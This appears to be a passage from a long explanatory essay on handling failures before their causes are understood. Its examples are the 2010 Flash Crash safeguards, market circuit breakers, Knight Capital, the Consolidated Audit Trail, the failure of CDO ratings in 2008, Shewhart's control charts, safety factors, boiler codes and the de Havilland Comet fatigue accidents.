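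The safeguards came before a full explanation of the crash. The five-second halt happened while the crash was still going on. Exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Within two weeks, the exchanges had proposed a rule to stop trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes, as the SEC's chair told Congress on 20 May. The SEC approved the rule in June, more than three months before the full report.

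People can therefore limit the damage from a failure before they agree on its cause. But designing the five-second halt took some understanding of how stop orders set one another off. Nobody can be certain that the halt caused the recovery, which might have begun anyway. The protection was also incomplete. If an investor's automatic order sold a share for half its usual price, the 50% drop was below the 60% line and the investor had to bear the loss.

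### How trading halts work

A trading halt automatically stops trading after prices move by a set amount. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. Futures exchanges also responded to that crash by setting daily price limits (Sidley, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020).

The current thresholds for market-wide trading halts date from a 2012 reform. All US trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13% below that close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can stop the market only once a day. These rules began as a trial. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) sets out the exchange's request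 to make them permanent, which the SEC approved in 2022.

Since 2013, single shares have had a different system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. The band is normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, and it is wider for very cheap shares. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Nobody can now sell a $40 share for a penny during normal hours, whatever the reason for the order. The 2010 rule stopped trading only after the price had moved too far, whereas the bands prevent most bad trades.

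The market-wide halts were first triggered under the new thresholds in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 caused share prices to collapse. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in eight trading days, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | S&P 500 at the close, against the previous close |
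|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms and fund managers, so they were partly judging their own rules. They also could not observe how the same four days would have gone without a halt. On three of those days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The rules are meant to slow a fall and give buyers time to return, so the lower closes don't mean they failed. A halt could not have changed the fact that the pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth less.

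The group's report also shows how much work a simple rule requires. The exchanges rehearse market-wide halts several times a year. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, they discovered that the official data feed would have rejected closing prices after a 20% fall, because its software did not accept certain trade messages during a halt. They also found that exchanges had different plans for opening the next morning. They fixed both problems in March 2020. Without the rehearsals, they would have found these problems only after a real one-day fall of 20%.

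### Can a halt make people sell faster?

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, to avoid being stuck with falling shares. If enough of them do, the price reaches the halt threshold sooner, or on a day when it otherwise would not have. Economists call this the magnet effect.

At the start of 2016, China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. After the first halt, investors had rushed to sell before a further fall of two percentage points locked them in until the next day.

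The case suggests that the rule worsened the fall, but Chinese shares were already under pressure, so part of the fall would have happened without it. A model by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing supports the suspicion about the rule. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares know they can't sell during a halt, so they sell some of their shares beforehand. This makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely.

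There is less evidence from the United States. Before 2020, the market-wide halts had stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were much lower. The Dow reached the first threshold that afternoon and the second less than half an hour after trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group opposed lowering today's first threshold to 5% because of the industry's earlier experience with levels that were too low. March 2020 adds little evidence, because three of its four halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, the S&P 500 reached the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions.

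So traders try to anticipate the halt too. Setting a threshold far from ordinary price moves, and far from the next threshold, seems to reduce the problem. But regulators learned this by trying thresholds that worked badly, and they may have to learn it again if trading moves to AI systems that predict one another's behaviour.

### Knight Capital

A halt responds to prices, so it can miss a disaster that happens mainly inside one firm. In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, prepared new software for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

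The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag (a setting that switches a function on) that had once activated this old function. When orders carrying the flag arrived on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which kept sending out share orders without registering that Knight had already bought or sold enough.

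Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, the engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started running the old function too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days.

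Knight's trades did not trigger the market-wide halts, because the index barely moved. The single-share halts of that time did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and many of the affected shares never moved far enough to trigger one afterwards. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and most of the damage consisted of unwanted positions worth billions of dollars. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few shares.

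A working limit on Knight's own trading would have helped. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any program that could block orders. An SEC rule adopted after the Flash Crash already required brokers to have working controls of this kind, and in 2013 Knight paid $12 million for breaking it. Knight's engineers could read every line of the faulty code, but they had no quick way to see which server was sending the orders and no way to stop the orders while they looked.

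### A tracing system for markets

Programmers locate faults of this sort by tracing, which means recording the path of one request through a system. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does much the same for US markets in shares and share options. Brokers and exchanges must report every order they receive, along with any change, cancellation, transfer to another firm or exchange, and resulting trade. Each event is recorded with a precise time and a code linking it to the customer who placed the order. The database takes in hundreds of billions of records on a typical day.

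The SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in U.S. markets, in July 2012, largely because of the Flash Crash. Investigators had spent months collecting records from different exchanges. These records were in different formats and often did not identify the customer. Under the new rule, the data have to arrive by eight o'clock the next morning.

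Building the CAT took much longer than the kind of investigation it was meant to speed up. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges hired a contractor, then replaced it in 2019 after repeated delays. Brokers began to report in June 2020, and the part that holds customer information was not fully in use until 2024, twelve years after the order. The CAT still does not cover futures. If the fall of 6 May 2010 happened today, the CAT would show how it spread through the stock market, but the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts would appear only in the records of the CME and the CFTC.

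Its legal position has also weakened. Critics object to a single database of every American investor's trades, and a lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024 calls it an unconstitutional search. In February 2025 the SEC allowed brokers to stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades by the code, but they have to ask the broker who the person is.

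Paying for the CAT has caused as much trouble as privacy. By 2024 it cost more than $200 million a year to run, several times what the SEC had expected in 2016. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the fees between exchanges and brokers but let the exchanges pass their share on to the brokers. A federal appeals court struck the plan down in July 2025 because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges do this and had relied on an outdated cost estimate. The court left the database in place and sent the question of who should pay for it back to the SEC.

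## What did the 2008 crisis show about products that buyers could not assess?

An audit trail can show regulators who sold a security and when, but not whether it was worth the price. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold hundreds of billions of dollars of securities that few buyers could assess for themselves. Most buyers relied on credit ratings instead, and some of the highest-rated securities later lost more than half their value.

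### Pools, tranches and correlation

A bank can sell the right to receive repayments on the mortgages it has issued. Usually it pools thousands of mortgages and sells bonds that pay out what the borrowers pay in. These bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, are divided into layers called tranches. The senior tranche has the first claim on the money, while the junior tranches take the first losses and earn more interest in return. Rating agencies such as Moody's grade each tranche, from AAA for the safest down through AA, A and BBB to the riskier grades.

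A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool that consists mainly of bonds, often tranches of mortgage-backed securities. The dealer who sets up the CDO divides this pool into new tranches with new ratings.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a simplified example in which a CDO holds mortgages directly. A bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. Each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million, so it loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

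The chance of this depends on the correlation between defaults, or how much they tend to happen together. If the borrowers default independently, the chance is about 1 in 1,200. But borrowers share an economy. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a housing slump in which 30% of them default, and that only 5% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 10%, but the senior tranche now loses money in nearly every slump.

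| How borrowers default | Average number of defaults | Chance that the senior tranche loses money | Average loss when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% each | 10 | 0.08% | $2 million |
| Independently, 15% each | 15 | 7% | $2 million |
| 30% in a slump, 5% otherwise | 10 | 20% | $10 million |
| All together or not at all | 10 | 10% | $80 million |

An analyst who knows only that 10% of borrowers default on average therefore can't tell a negligible risk from a serious one. A small error in the default rate matters too. Arora and colleagues write that if the rate were 15%, the senior tranche would pay in full roughly 99.9% of the time, but the probability works out to about 93%.

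### Why the ratings were wrong

The first CDOs held many kinds of debt, including loans for aircraft and prefabricated homes, so it was reasonable to assume that defaults would have a low correlation. Many of these loans went bad in the recession of 2000 and 2001, and managers turned to mortgages. By 2006 the pools consisted mostly of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) and pieces of other CDOs, according to *Collateral Damage*, a study by Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

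The rating agencies kept assuming a low correlation. They treated a CDO as more diversified if its bonds came from different dealers. But each dealer had already spread its mortgages across the country, because the agencies rewarded that too. The dealers' pools were therefore similar, and a nationwide slowdown in house prices would hurt them all. In Brunnermeier's terms, the agencies left such a slowdown out of 𝓘, the set of changes under which their answer had to hold.

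In early 2007 most forecasters expected subprime pools to lose between 3% and 5%. The BBB bonds would be worthless once losses reached about 8%, whereas the AAA bonds from the same pools were safe until losses reached about 23%. Dealers made CDOs from the BBB bonds and sold new AAA tranches, the lower of which was protected until the CDO had lost about 25%. On paper that tranche was as safe as an ordinary AAA subprime bond. But the CDO consisted of BBB bonds, so if losses reached about 8% across the pools, roughly twice the forecast, all its tranches would be worthless, including the AAA ones.

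Credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a particular bond fails, made the problem worse. A CDO can take on a bond's risk by selling these swaps without owning the bond, so dealers could use the same bond repeatedly. Cordell and colleagues found that about 5,500 BBB subprime bonds appeared in CDOs almost 37,000 times. The agencies rated one CDO at a time, so they had little opportunity to notice the repetition.

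Another agency's rating would not have helped investors much. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between AAA tranches rated by all three big agencies and those rated only by Moody's and S&P, which suggests that the agencies used similar models.

### What the bonds lost

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs of this type, issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion. They put the losses at $420 billion, or 65%. Investors had suffered 71% of those losses by March 2011, and the rest was an estimate.

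| Original rating | Average loss, all years | CDOs issued in 1999–2000 | CDOs issued in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior AAA | 55% | 4% | 76% |
| Junior AAA | 80% | 10% | 93% |
| AA | 91% | 88% | 98% |
| A | 93% | 66% | 99% |
| BBB | 91% | 93% | 98% |

The early AAA tranches did much better, partly because their pools were more varied and house prices rose for years after dealers issued them. Even analysts who recognised the disaster underestimated it. In early 2008, one group expected the senior AAA tranches of the riskier CDOs from 2006 and 2007 to lose 43% on average, but Cordell and colleagues put the figure at more than 70%.

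In 2018, the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig reached what looks like the opposite result. They found that AAA mortgage-backed securities issued before the crisis without federal agency backing had lost, on average, only 2.3% of their principal by the end of 2013. The subprime ones did particularly well.

Both findings can be true because they concern different products. Ospina and Uhlig studied bonds with the first claim on mortgage payments, while Cordell and colleagues studied CDOs made mostly of bonds with a later claim. If a subprime pool loses 20%, its AAA bonds still pay in full, but its BBB bonds and a CDO made of similar bonds pay nothing. Ospina and Uhlig's figure leaves out the fall in market prices, which hurt investors who had to sell during the panic.

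### Could buyers have checked?

In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated that a careful investor would have had to read about 200 pages of documents for a mortgage-backed security. For a CDO-squared, a CDO made mainly of tranches of other CDOs, his estimate was more than a billion pages.

The figure of a billion pages is hard to reproduce. The average CDO in Cordell and colleagues' data held 137 assets, so a CDO-squared would depend on about 137 × 137 bonds, with about 3.8 million pages in total. Many of the bonds would be duplicates, so the total would be lower still. Even so, a full-time reader would need about 30 years to read 3.8 million pages at a page a minute.

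Cordell and colleagues reply that nobody had to read all this. Investment banks used a program called Intex that listed the contents of most CDOs and calculated how losses would pass through the tranches, and data on the individual mortgages were also for sale. An investor could therefore have tested what would happen if all the BBB bonds failed together. In April 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime bonds were at risk of a downgrade if growth in house prices merely slowed to 5%.

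This shows that some people could in principle have assessed CDOs, but it makes checking them sound easier than it was. Cordell and colleagues themselves had trouble working out which CDOs belonged to this market and how much those CDOs had lost. Ten of the CDOs came with no details of their assets, and mortgage data got worse as lenders became careless.

Many sellers did not understand the products much better than the buyers did. The four dealers whose CDOs performed worst were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, although the differences between dealers were small. All four had kept large amounts of the senior tranches. Citigroup alone wrote off $34 billion on such CDOs, which it probably would not have held if it had known what they were worth.

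### Tampering that buyers can't find

Other sellers did know more than their customers. In 2010 the SEC accused Goldman Sachs of letting a hedge fund help choose the contents of a CDO it was betting against, without telling the buyers. The buyers lost almost $1 billion, and Goldman later paid $550 million to settle the case.

Arora, Brunnermeier and colleagues ask whether a buyer could detect a seller who did something like this in full view. Their answer relies on problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from the product takes much longer. With numbers of a thousand digits, no known method would finish in a plausible time on an ordinary computer.

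In their model, a bank owns many classes of mortgages. Some classes are "lemons" that will default, and only the bank knows which. The bank divides the mortgages among many CDOs, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its mortgages default. If the bank divides them at random, the lemons spread out and do little harm. But the bank can choose a few CDOs and put just enough extra lemons into each to make it likely to fail. It then sells all the CDOs at the same price.

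Buyers can see which mortgages are in which CDO. To find the trick, they must find a group of mortgage classes that appears too often in some group of CDOs, without knowing either group beforehand. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 suspect classes out of 100, and real portfolios may have far more classes. Only a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every combination.

The result assumes that no fast method exists for finding an unusually dense cluster of links hidden in a random network. Most computer scientists who work on this problem believe this, but nobody has proved it. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) points out that the assumption is not about worst cases, which matters because a problem can be very hard in a few contrived cases but easy in the ones buyers meet.

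The paper does not show that any bank hid lemons in this way. It also assumes that mortgages in different classes default independently and that buyers have the right model of defaults, whereas the main mistake before 2008 was about the correlation between defaults. So it doesn't explain the losses in Cordell and colleagues' data. Its separate warning is that a better model would not have protected buyers from a seller who knew more than they did.

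Sellers can protect buyers without solving the hard problem. A bank that sells its whole portfolio as a single CDO cannot put the worst mortgages into particular CDOs. It can also keep the junior tranche, so it takes the first losses if the mortgages are bad. In practice, dealers passed on much of this risk. Cordell and colleagues found that between 58% and 74% of CDO bonds rated BBB to AA, by value, ended up in other CDOs.

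### Can simple rules do better?

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argue that regulators responded to complex products with rules that were also too complex. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays about the same, without solving equations of flight. Similarly, a simple rule for banks may work better than a complicated one when nobody knows the true probabilities. Because crises are rare, a formula with many adjustable parts can fit the last crisis closely and still fail in the next.

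Two ratios measure a bank's capital against its assets. The leverage ratio is the bank's core capital divided by its total assets (Dowd 2016, *The Average Leverage Ratio across the UK Banking System*). The risk-weighted ratio first multiplies the value of each asset by a number meant to represent its risk. Under the rules for US banks before the crisis, AAA mortgage bonds generally had a weight of 20%. A bank with $100 of them counted $20, and needed capital of 8% of that, or $1.60.

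Haldane and Madouros took about 100 large banks worldwide and checked which ratio, measured at the end of 2006, better distinguished those that later failed or needed rescue from the rest. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for the leverage ratio but not for the risk-weighted ratio. In 2014, David Aikman, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues tested a short series of yes-or-no questions on similar data, starting with whether a bank's leverage ratio was below a certain level. The questions identified vulnerable banks about as well as more complicated statistical models, but also flagged many banks that survived.

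These tests cover a single crisis, so the same rule might do worse in the next one. Banks also change their behaviour once a measure becomes a rule. If every $100 of assets requires the same capital, a bank can replace government bonds with risky loans and earn more without raising more capital. Few countries had a binding leverage rule in 2006, so most of the banks in the tests had little reason to manipulate the ratio. If they had manipulated it, it might have predicted failure less well.

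But complex rules do not prevent this kind of gaming. The agencies had published enough about their methods for dealers to work out how large a cushion a AAA rating required, and the rating then gave the buyer a low risk weight. The sensible course is to impose both kinds of limit, because a bank that takes more risk to get around the leverage ratio will then need more capital under the risk weights. The international Basel III rules do this, as Haldane explained in a 2017 speech reproduced in Macrosynergy's *How bank regulatory reform has changed macro trading*. The United States has recently moved part of the way back by cutting the leverage requirement for its largest banks, which Levine (2026) counts among the signs that it is weakening effective regulation.

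### Ignorance, false confidence or leverage?

The best explanation for the losses on the CDOs themselves is false confidence in an assumption about how closely defaults were correlated, not ignorance alone. Buyers of AAA mortgage-backed securities knew no more about the individual borrowers than CDO buyers did, but most who could wait got nearly all their money back because their cushion against losses was large enough to cover what they didn't know. The cushion for CDO buyers looked just as large, but it depended on the false assumption about correlation.

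Buyers' inability to assess CDOs does not fully explain why the losses set off a worldwide crisis. When the internet boom ended in 2000, US shares lost roughly $5 trillion, more than ten times the losses on CDOs, and the banking system survived. Shareholders had mostly used their own money, whereas the banks that held CDOs had mostly borrowed. A bank with $1.60 of capital for every $100 of CDOs could absorb a loss of only 1.6%. As losses spread, banks hoarded cash and sold what they could, which pushed down the prices of assets that other banks still held.

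Leverage and false confidence are connected, because the ratings made so little capital seem enough. But leverage is easier to limit in advance, since a regulator can require more capital without knowing which assumption will turn out to be wrong.

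## How do engineers run industrial processes they cannot fully explain?

Engineers protect factories and machines in ways similar to how a bank's capital absorbs losses that nobody foresaw. Industrial engineers design and control production systems, which combine people, machines, materials and information to make goods. They seldom have a complete theory of these systems. For example, nobody can say exactly why one bolt comes out a hundredth of a millimetre thicker than the last, so a factory has to make bolts without that explanation.

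### Shewhart's control chart

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out a rule for when a factory should look for an explanation and when it should not. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks readers to write the letter "a" several times, making the letters as alike as they can. The letters will still differ because of the paper, the pencil and many other influences that nobody could list in full. But each person's letters vary only within a certain range, and other people can tell them apart from anyone else's.

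Shewhart called any unknown cause of variation a chance cause. Some systems of chance causes are steady enough to allow prediction. People can predict that about half of a hundred penny tosses will be heads, even thirty years from now, though they can't predict any single toss. The causes that affect a share's price are not steady enough to predict it that far ahead. Shewhart considered a process controlled if people could use past experience to predict, within limits, how it would vary. An assignable cause, such as a worn tool, is one that disturbs this steady pattern and that people can find and remove.

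To use a control chart, engineers plot a measurement over time and draw limits above and below its average. They leave variation inside the limits unexplained, and search for an assignable cause only when a point falls outside. This saves money and prevents harmful corrections. If an operator adjusts a steady machine after each item to cancel that item's full deviation, the next item has its own random deviation plus the reverse of the previous one, which doubles the variance of the output.

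Shewhart gives a year of inspection results for two types of telephone apparatus. The average share of defective items, p, was 1.09% for type A and 0.95% for type B. Even in a steady process, this share varies from month to month by chance. If inspectors examine n items a month, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is:

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For type A, n averaged 483, so σ is √(0.0109 × 0.9891/483), or about 0.47 percentage points. Engineers usually set the limits at three standard deviations from the average. The lower limit is below zero for both types, so only the upper one matters.

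| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number inspected per month | 483 | 149 |
| Average share defective (p) | 1.09% | 0.95% |
| One standard deviation (σ) | 0.47 points | 0.79 points |
| Upper limit (p + 3σ) | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Worst month | 3.01% | 3.03% |
| Months above the limit | 2 | 0 |

The worst months for types A and B were almost equally bad, but only type A's justified searching for a cause. Inspectors examined far fewer items of type B, so chance could more easily produce a figure of 3%.

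The limits sometimes cause false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one point in 370 from a steady process will fall outside the limits, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*. Counts of rare defects do not follow that distribution closely. For type B, five or more defective items out of 149 would be above the limit, and chance alone would produce that result about once in 70 months.

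Engineers could avoid more false alarms by widening the limits, but they would take longer to notice real faults. Detection can be slow even with the usual limits. In an example from Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet*, a process has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and inspectors take samples of four items. The limits for the sample average are 1.5 and 4.5. If a fault moves the process average to 3.5, each sample has only about a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits, so detecting the fault takes 44 samples on average. A factory that took one sample an hour would typically need nearly two days.

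Shewhart thought his control limits had to be justified by "empirical evidence that it works", since statistical theory could not prove them right. He followed about thirty items that the telephone industry made in large numbers. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, as engineers removed assignable causes, the share of results under control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. He had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

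He also admitted that this evidence showed only that engineers could find causes for points outside the limits, not that they would fail to find any for points inside. A study of electrical insulation provided some of the missing evidence. Engineers took 204 measurements of a new material and plotted the averages of successive groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits, so the engineers looked for causes, found some and removed them. All the averages in the next series fell inside the limits. The engineers kept searching because the material was important, but they found no more causes.

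The method works only if the process is stable, because the limits come from past results. The measurement also has to reflect the harm people want to prevent. A mill may control the thickness of its steel plates perfectly and still sell brittle ones if nobody tests for brittleness. A controlled process can also be unsafe if its steady rate of defects is too high for the product's use.

### Safety factors

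A safety factor is the load that would break a structure divided by the greatest load engineers expect it to carry. The lift rope in the earlier example could bear 6,000 kg and had to carry 1,400 kg, so its safety factor was about 4.3. The spare strength covers a weak batch of steel, a mistake in the calculations or two extra passengers, and the engineer does not have to know which will occur.

But a safety factor is only as reliable as the estimates of strength and load used to calculate it. After ten years of rust, the same rope could bear only 1,100 kg, and its true safety factor was less than 1. Large factors are also expensive, especially in aircraft, where every kilogram of extra metal takes the place of fuel or passengers. Aircraft designers therefore accept much smaller factors than lift makers do, so they have to know the loads and materials more precisely.

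### Testing propellers without a complete theory

Sometimes engineers have no theory good enough to base a design on. In 1916, no theory could accurately predict how well a new aircraft propeller would perform, so William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began to test propellers systematically. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, later used their work as a case study in engineering method. Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists his 1979 article about the tests.

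Vincenti calls the method parameter variation. The experimenter changes one feature of a design while holding the others fixed, measures the performance, and repeats this for each feature. Durand and Lesley began with 48 model propellers, which differed in features such as the width of the blades and their pitch (how far the propeller would advance in one turn if the air did not give way). They tested each model in a wind tunnel under different conditions. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* reports a second round of tests, which added 16 propellers of other forms and one with adjustable pitch. Designers could use the results to choose a propeller for a given aircraft without calculating how air flowed around the blades.

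The method still required some theory, because the models were smaller than real propellers. Two propellers of the same shape perform in nearly the same way, relative to their size and speed, if they have the same value of V/(nD), where V is the speed of the air, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. For example, a propeller 9 feet across that turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 150 feet per second has a V/(nD) of 150/(25 × 9), or about 0.67. A 3-foot model turning at the same rate needs a wind of only 50 feet per second to match it. The rule also meant that the experimenters did not have to test every combination of speed, rotation and diameter.

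Engineers also checked the rule against full-size propellers. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (1926), Durand and Lesley compared models with five full-size propellers on a real aircraft. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6% to 10% higher in flight than the values predicted from the model tests. Designers could correct for an error of that size. They had less reason to trust the results outside the range of the tests, for instance when the blade tips approached the speed of sound.

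### How boilers became safer

Engineers also learn from failures. In the first decade of the twentieth century, steam boiler explosions killed 200 to 400 people in a typical year in the United States. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and inspected them regularly. It had a financial reason to be strict because it had to pay when a boiler it had approved exploded.

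Inspectors could still miss hidden damage. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a concealed crack at a seam where the steel plates overlapped. A boiler with overlapping plates is not perfectly round, so each rise in pressure bends the plate beside the seam. Over the years, a crack can grow under the overlap, where nobody can see it.

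Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adopted a model code in 1915. The code required the plates at the long seams of large boilers to meet edge to edge, with strips of metal on both sides, which kept the boiler round. It also required a safety factor of five. A boilermaker could follow these rules without knowing how cracks formed, because others had already learned this from earlier explosions.

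Between 1992 and 2001, American inspectors recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year. The code accounts for only part of this decline. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, so fewer people worked near boilers. Steel also improved, welding replaced rivets, and automatic controls replaced attendants, who could get tired.

Railways are a better comparison because the change there was faster. Federal inspection of locomotive boilers began in July 1911 under a separate law. Failures of these boilers and their fittings killed 91 people in the year to June 1912 and 13 in the year to June 1915. One explosion in San Antonio caused more than 20 of the 91 deaths, so the figures exaggerate the trend. But the railways could not have replaced most of their locomotives in three years, so inspections and repairs most likely explain much of the improvement.

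### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet had large safety margins, thorough tests and official approval, and it still failed. In May 1952 it became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, so cabin pressure had to exceed outside pressure by 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in most airliners of the time.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how De Havilland designed and tested the Comet's cabin to withstand pressure. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and set the design strength at twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two large sections of it at twice the working pressure.

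De Havilland wanted to be sure that the Comet's windows would not burst. It also believed that a cabin that survived twice its normal pressure would never fail from fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. The regulator and other experts agreed. When doubts arose in 1952 and 1953, the company repeatedly pressurised the front test section, and the metal cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so it took the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

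On 10 January 1954, a Comet airliner broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee looked for possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because gusts change the load on a wing far more often than flights change the pressure in a cabin. Engineers modified every part they suspected, and flights resumed on 23 March although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

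Both aircraft had passed a pressure test at 11 psi, one and a third times the working pressure, in the two months or so before they broke up. Such a test could show that a cabin was strong enough that day, but not how many more flights it would survive.

| Cabin | Highest pressure it had borne | Pressurised flights or cycles before it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Naples aircraft | 11 psi | 900 |
| Elba aircraft | 11 psi | 1,290 |
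| Comet in the investigators' tank | 11 psi | 3,060 |
| De Havilland's front test section | 16½ psi | about 18,000 |

The test section probably lasted so long because of the earlier tests at double pressure. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the corners of the windows, averaged over two or three inches of metal that would break at about 65,000 psi. Investigators later estimated the stress at the very edge to be about 43,000 psi. Doubling the pressure should have doubled this to 86,000 psi and torn the metal, but the metal at the corners stretched slightly and stayed stretched, which lowered the stress there whenever the cabin was pressurised again. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been tested at double pressure. The inquiry found no direct proof of this explanation but had no doubt that it accounted for at least part of the difference in how long they lasted.

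The result would have been weak evidence even without this effect. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, at such high stresses the longest-lived of a group of nominally identical structures may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. If the test section was one of the strongest, the weakest cabins might have failed after 2,000 flights.

The Comet's safety margin covered a known kind of failure, a cabin or window bursting at once under too much pressure. It did not cover the strain of thousands of ordinary flights, although the engineers thought it did. Like the CDO buyers' cushion, the margin looked large but depended on a false assumption. In Brunnermeier's terms, the engineers tested the cabin against one set of changes, 𝓘, and drew a conclusion about another.

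The inquiry's technical advisers noted that people had studied fatigue for more than a hundred years, and aircraft designers were already testing wings for it. But de Havilland did not know that the stress around the windows was high enough to make fatigue dangerous so early. The court found nobody negligent, because the company had followed what was then good engineering practice.

### How investigators found the cause

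Defenders of this way of working can reply that engineers did find the fault and correct it. After the Naples accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, built a water tank around the body of another Comet. The engineers filled the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more into the cabin to simulate the pressure of a flight. Compressed air would have destroyed the cabin and most of the evidence when the cabin burst, but water did much less damage. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the equipment could reproduce the strains of a three-hour flight in five minutes. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones.

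This showed that a cabin could fail from fatigue, but not that the one at Elba had. The navy had been searching the seabed there with underwater television cameras, and by the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight. Marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still intact, so the cabin had broken first. After the investigators widened the search, an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the roof with two small windows for radio aerials. The metal showed signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of one window.

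The evidence was strong but incomplete. Walter Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the accident, though he could not suggest another cause. Investigators could not reach the wreckage near Naples, so they could only infer that the second aircraft had failed in the same way.

The court could not say for certain where the first crack had started either, though it thought the bolt hole more likely than a small crack left from the manufacture of the aircraft. Engineers had to understand what made the cabin crack, but they could plan the repair without knowing exactly where the first crack began. A professor of metallurgy told the inquiry that the cabin could tolerate small flaws of either kind if designers lowered the general stress, so De Havilland planned to use thicker metal and redesign the windows.

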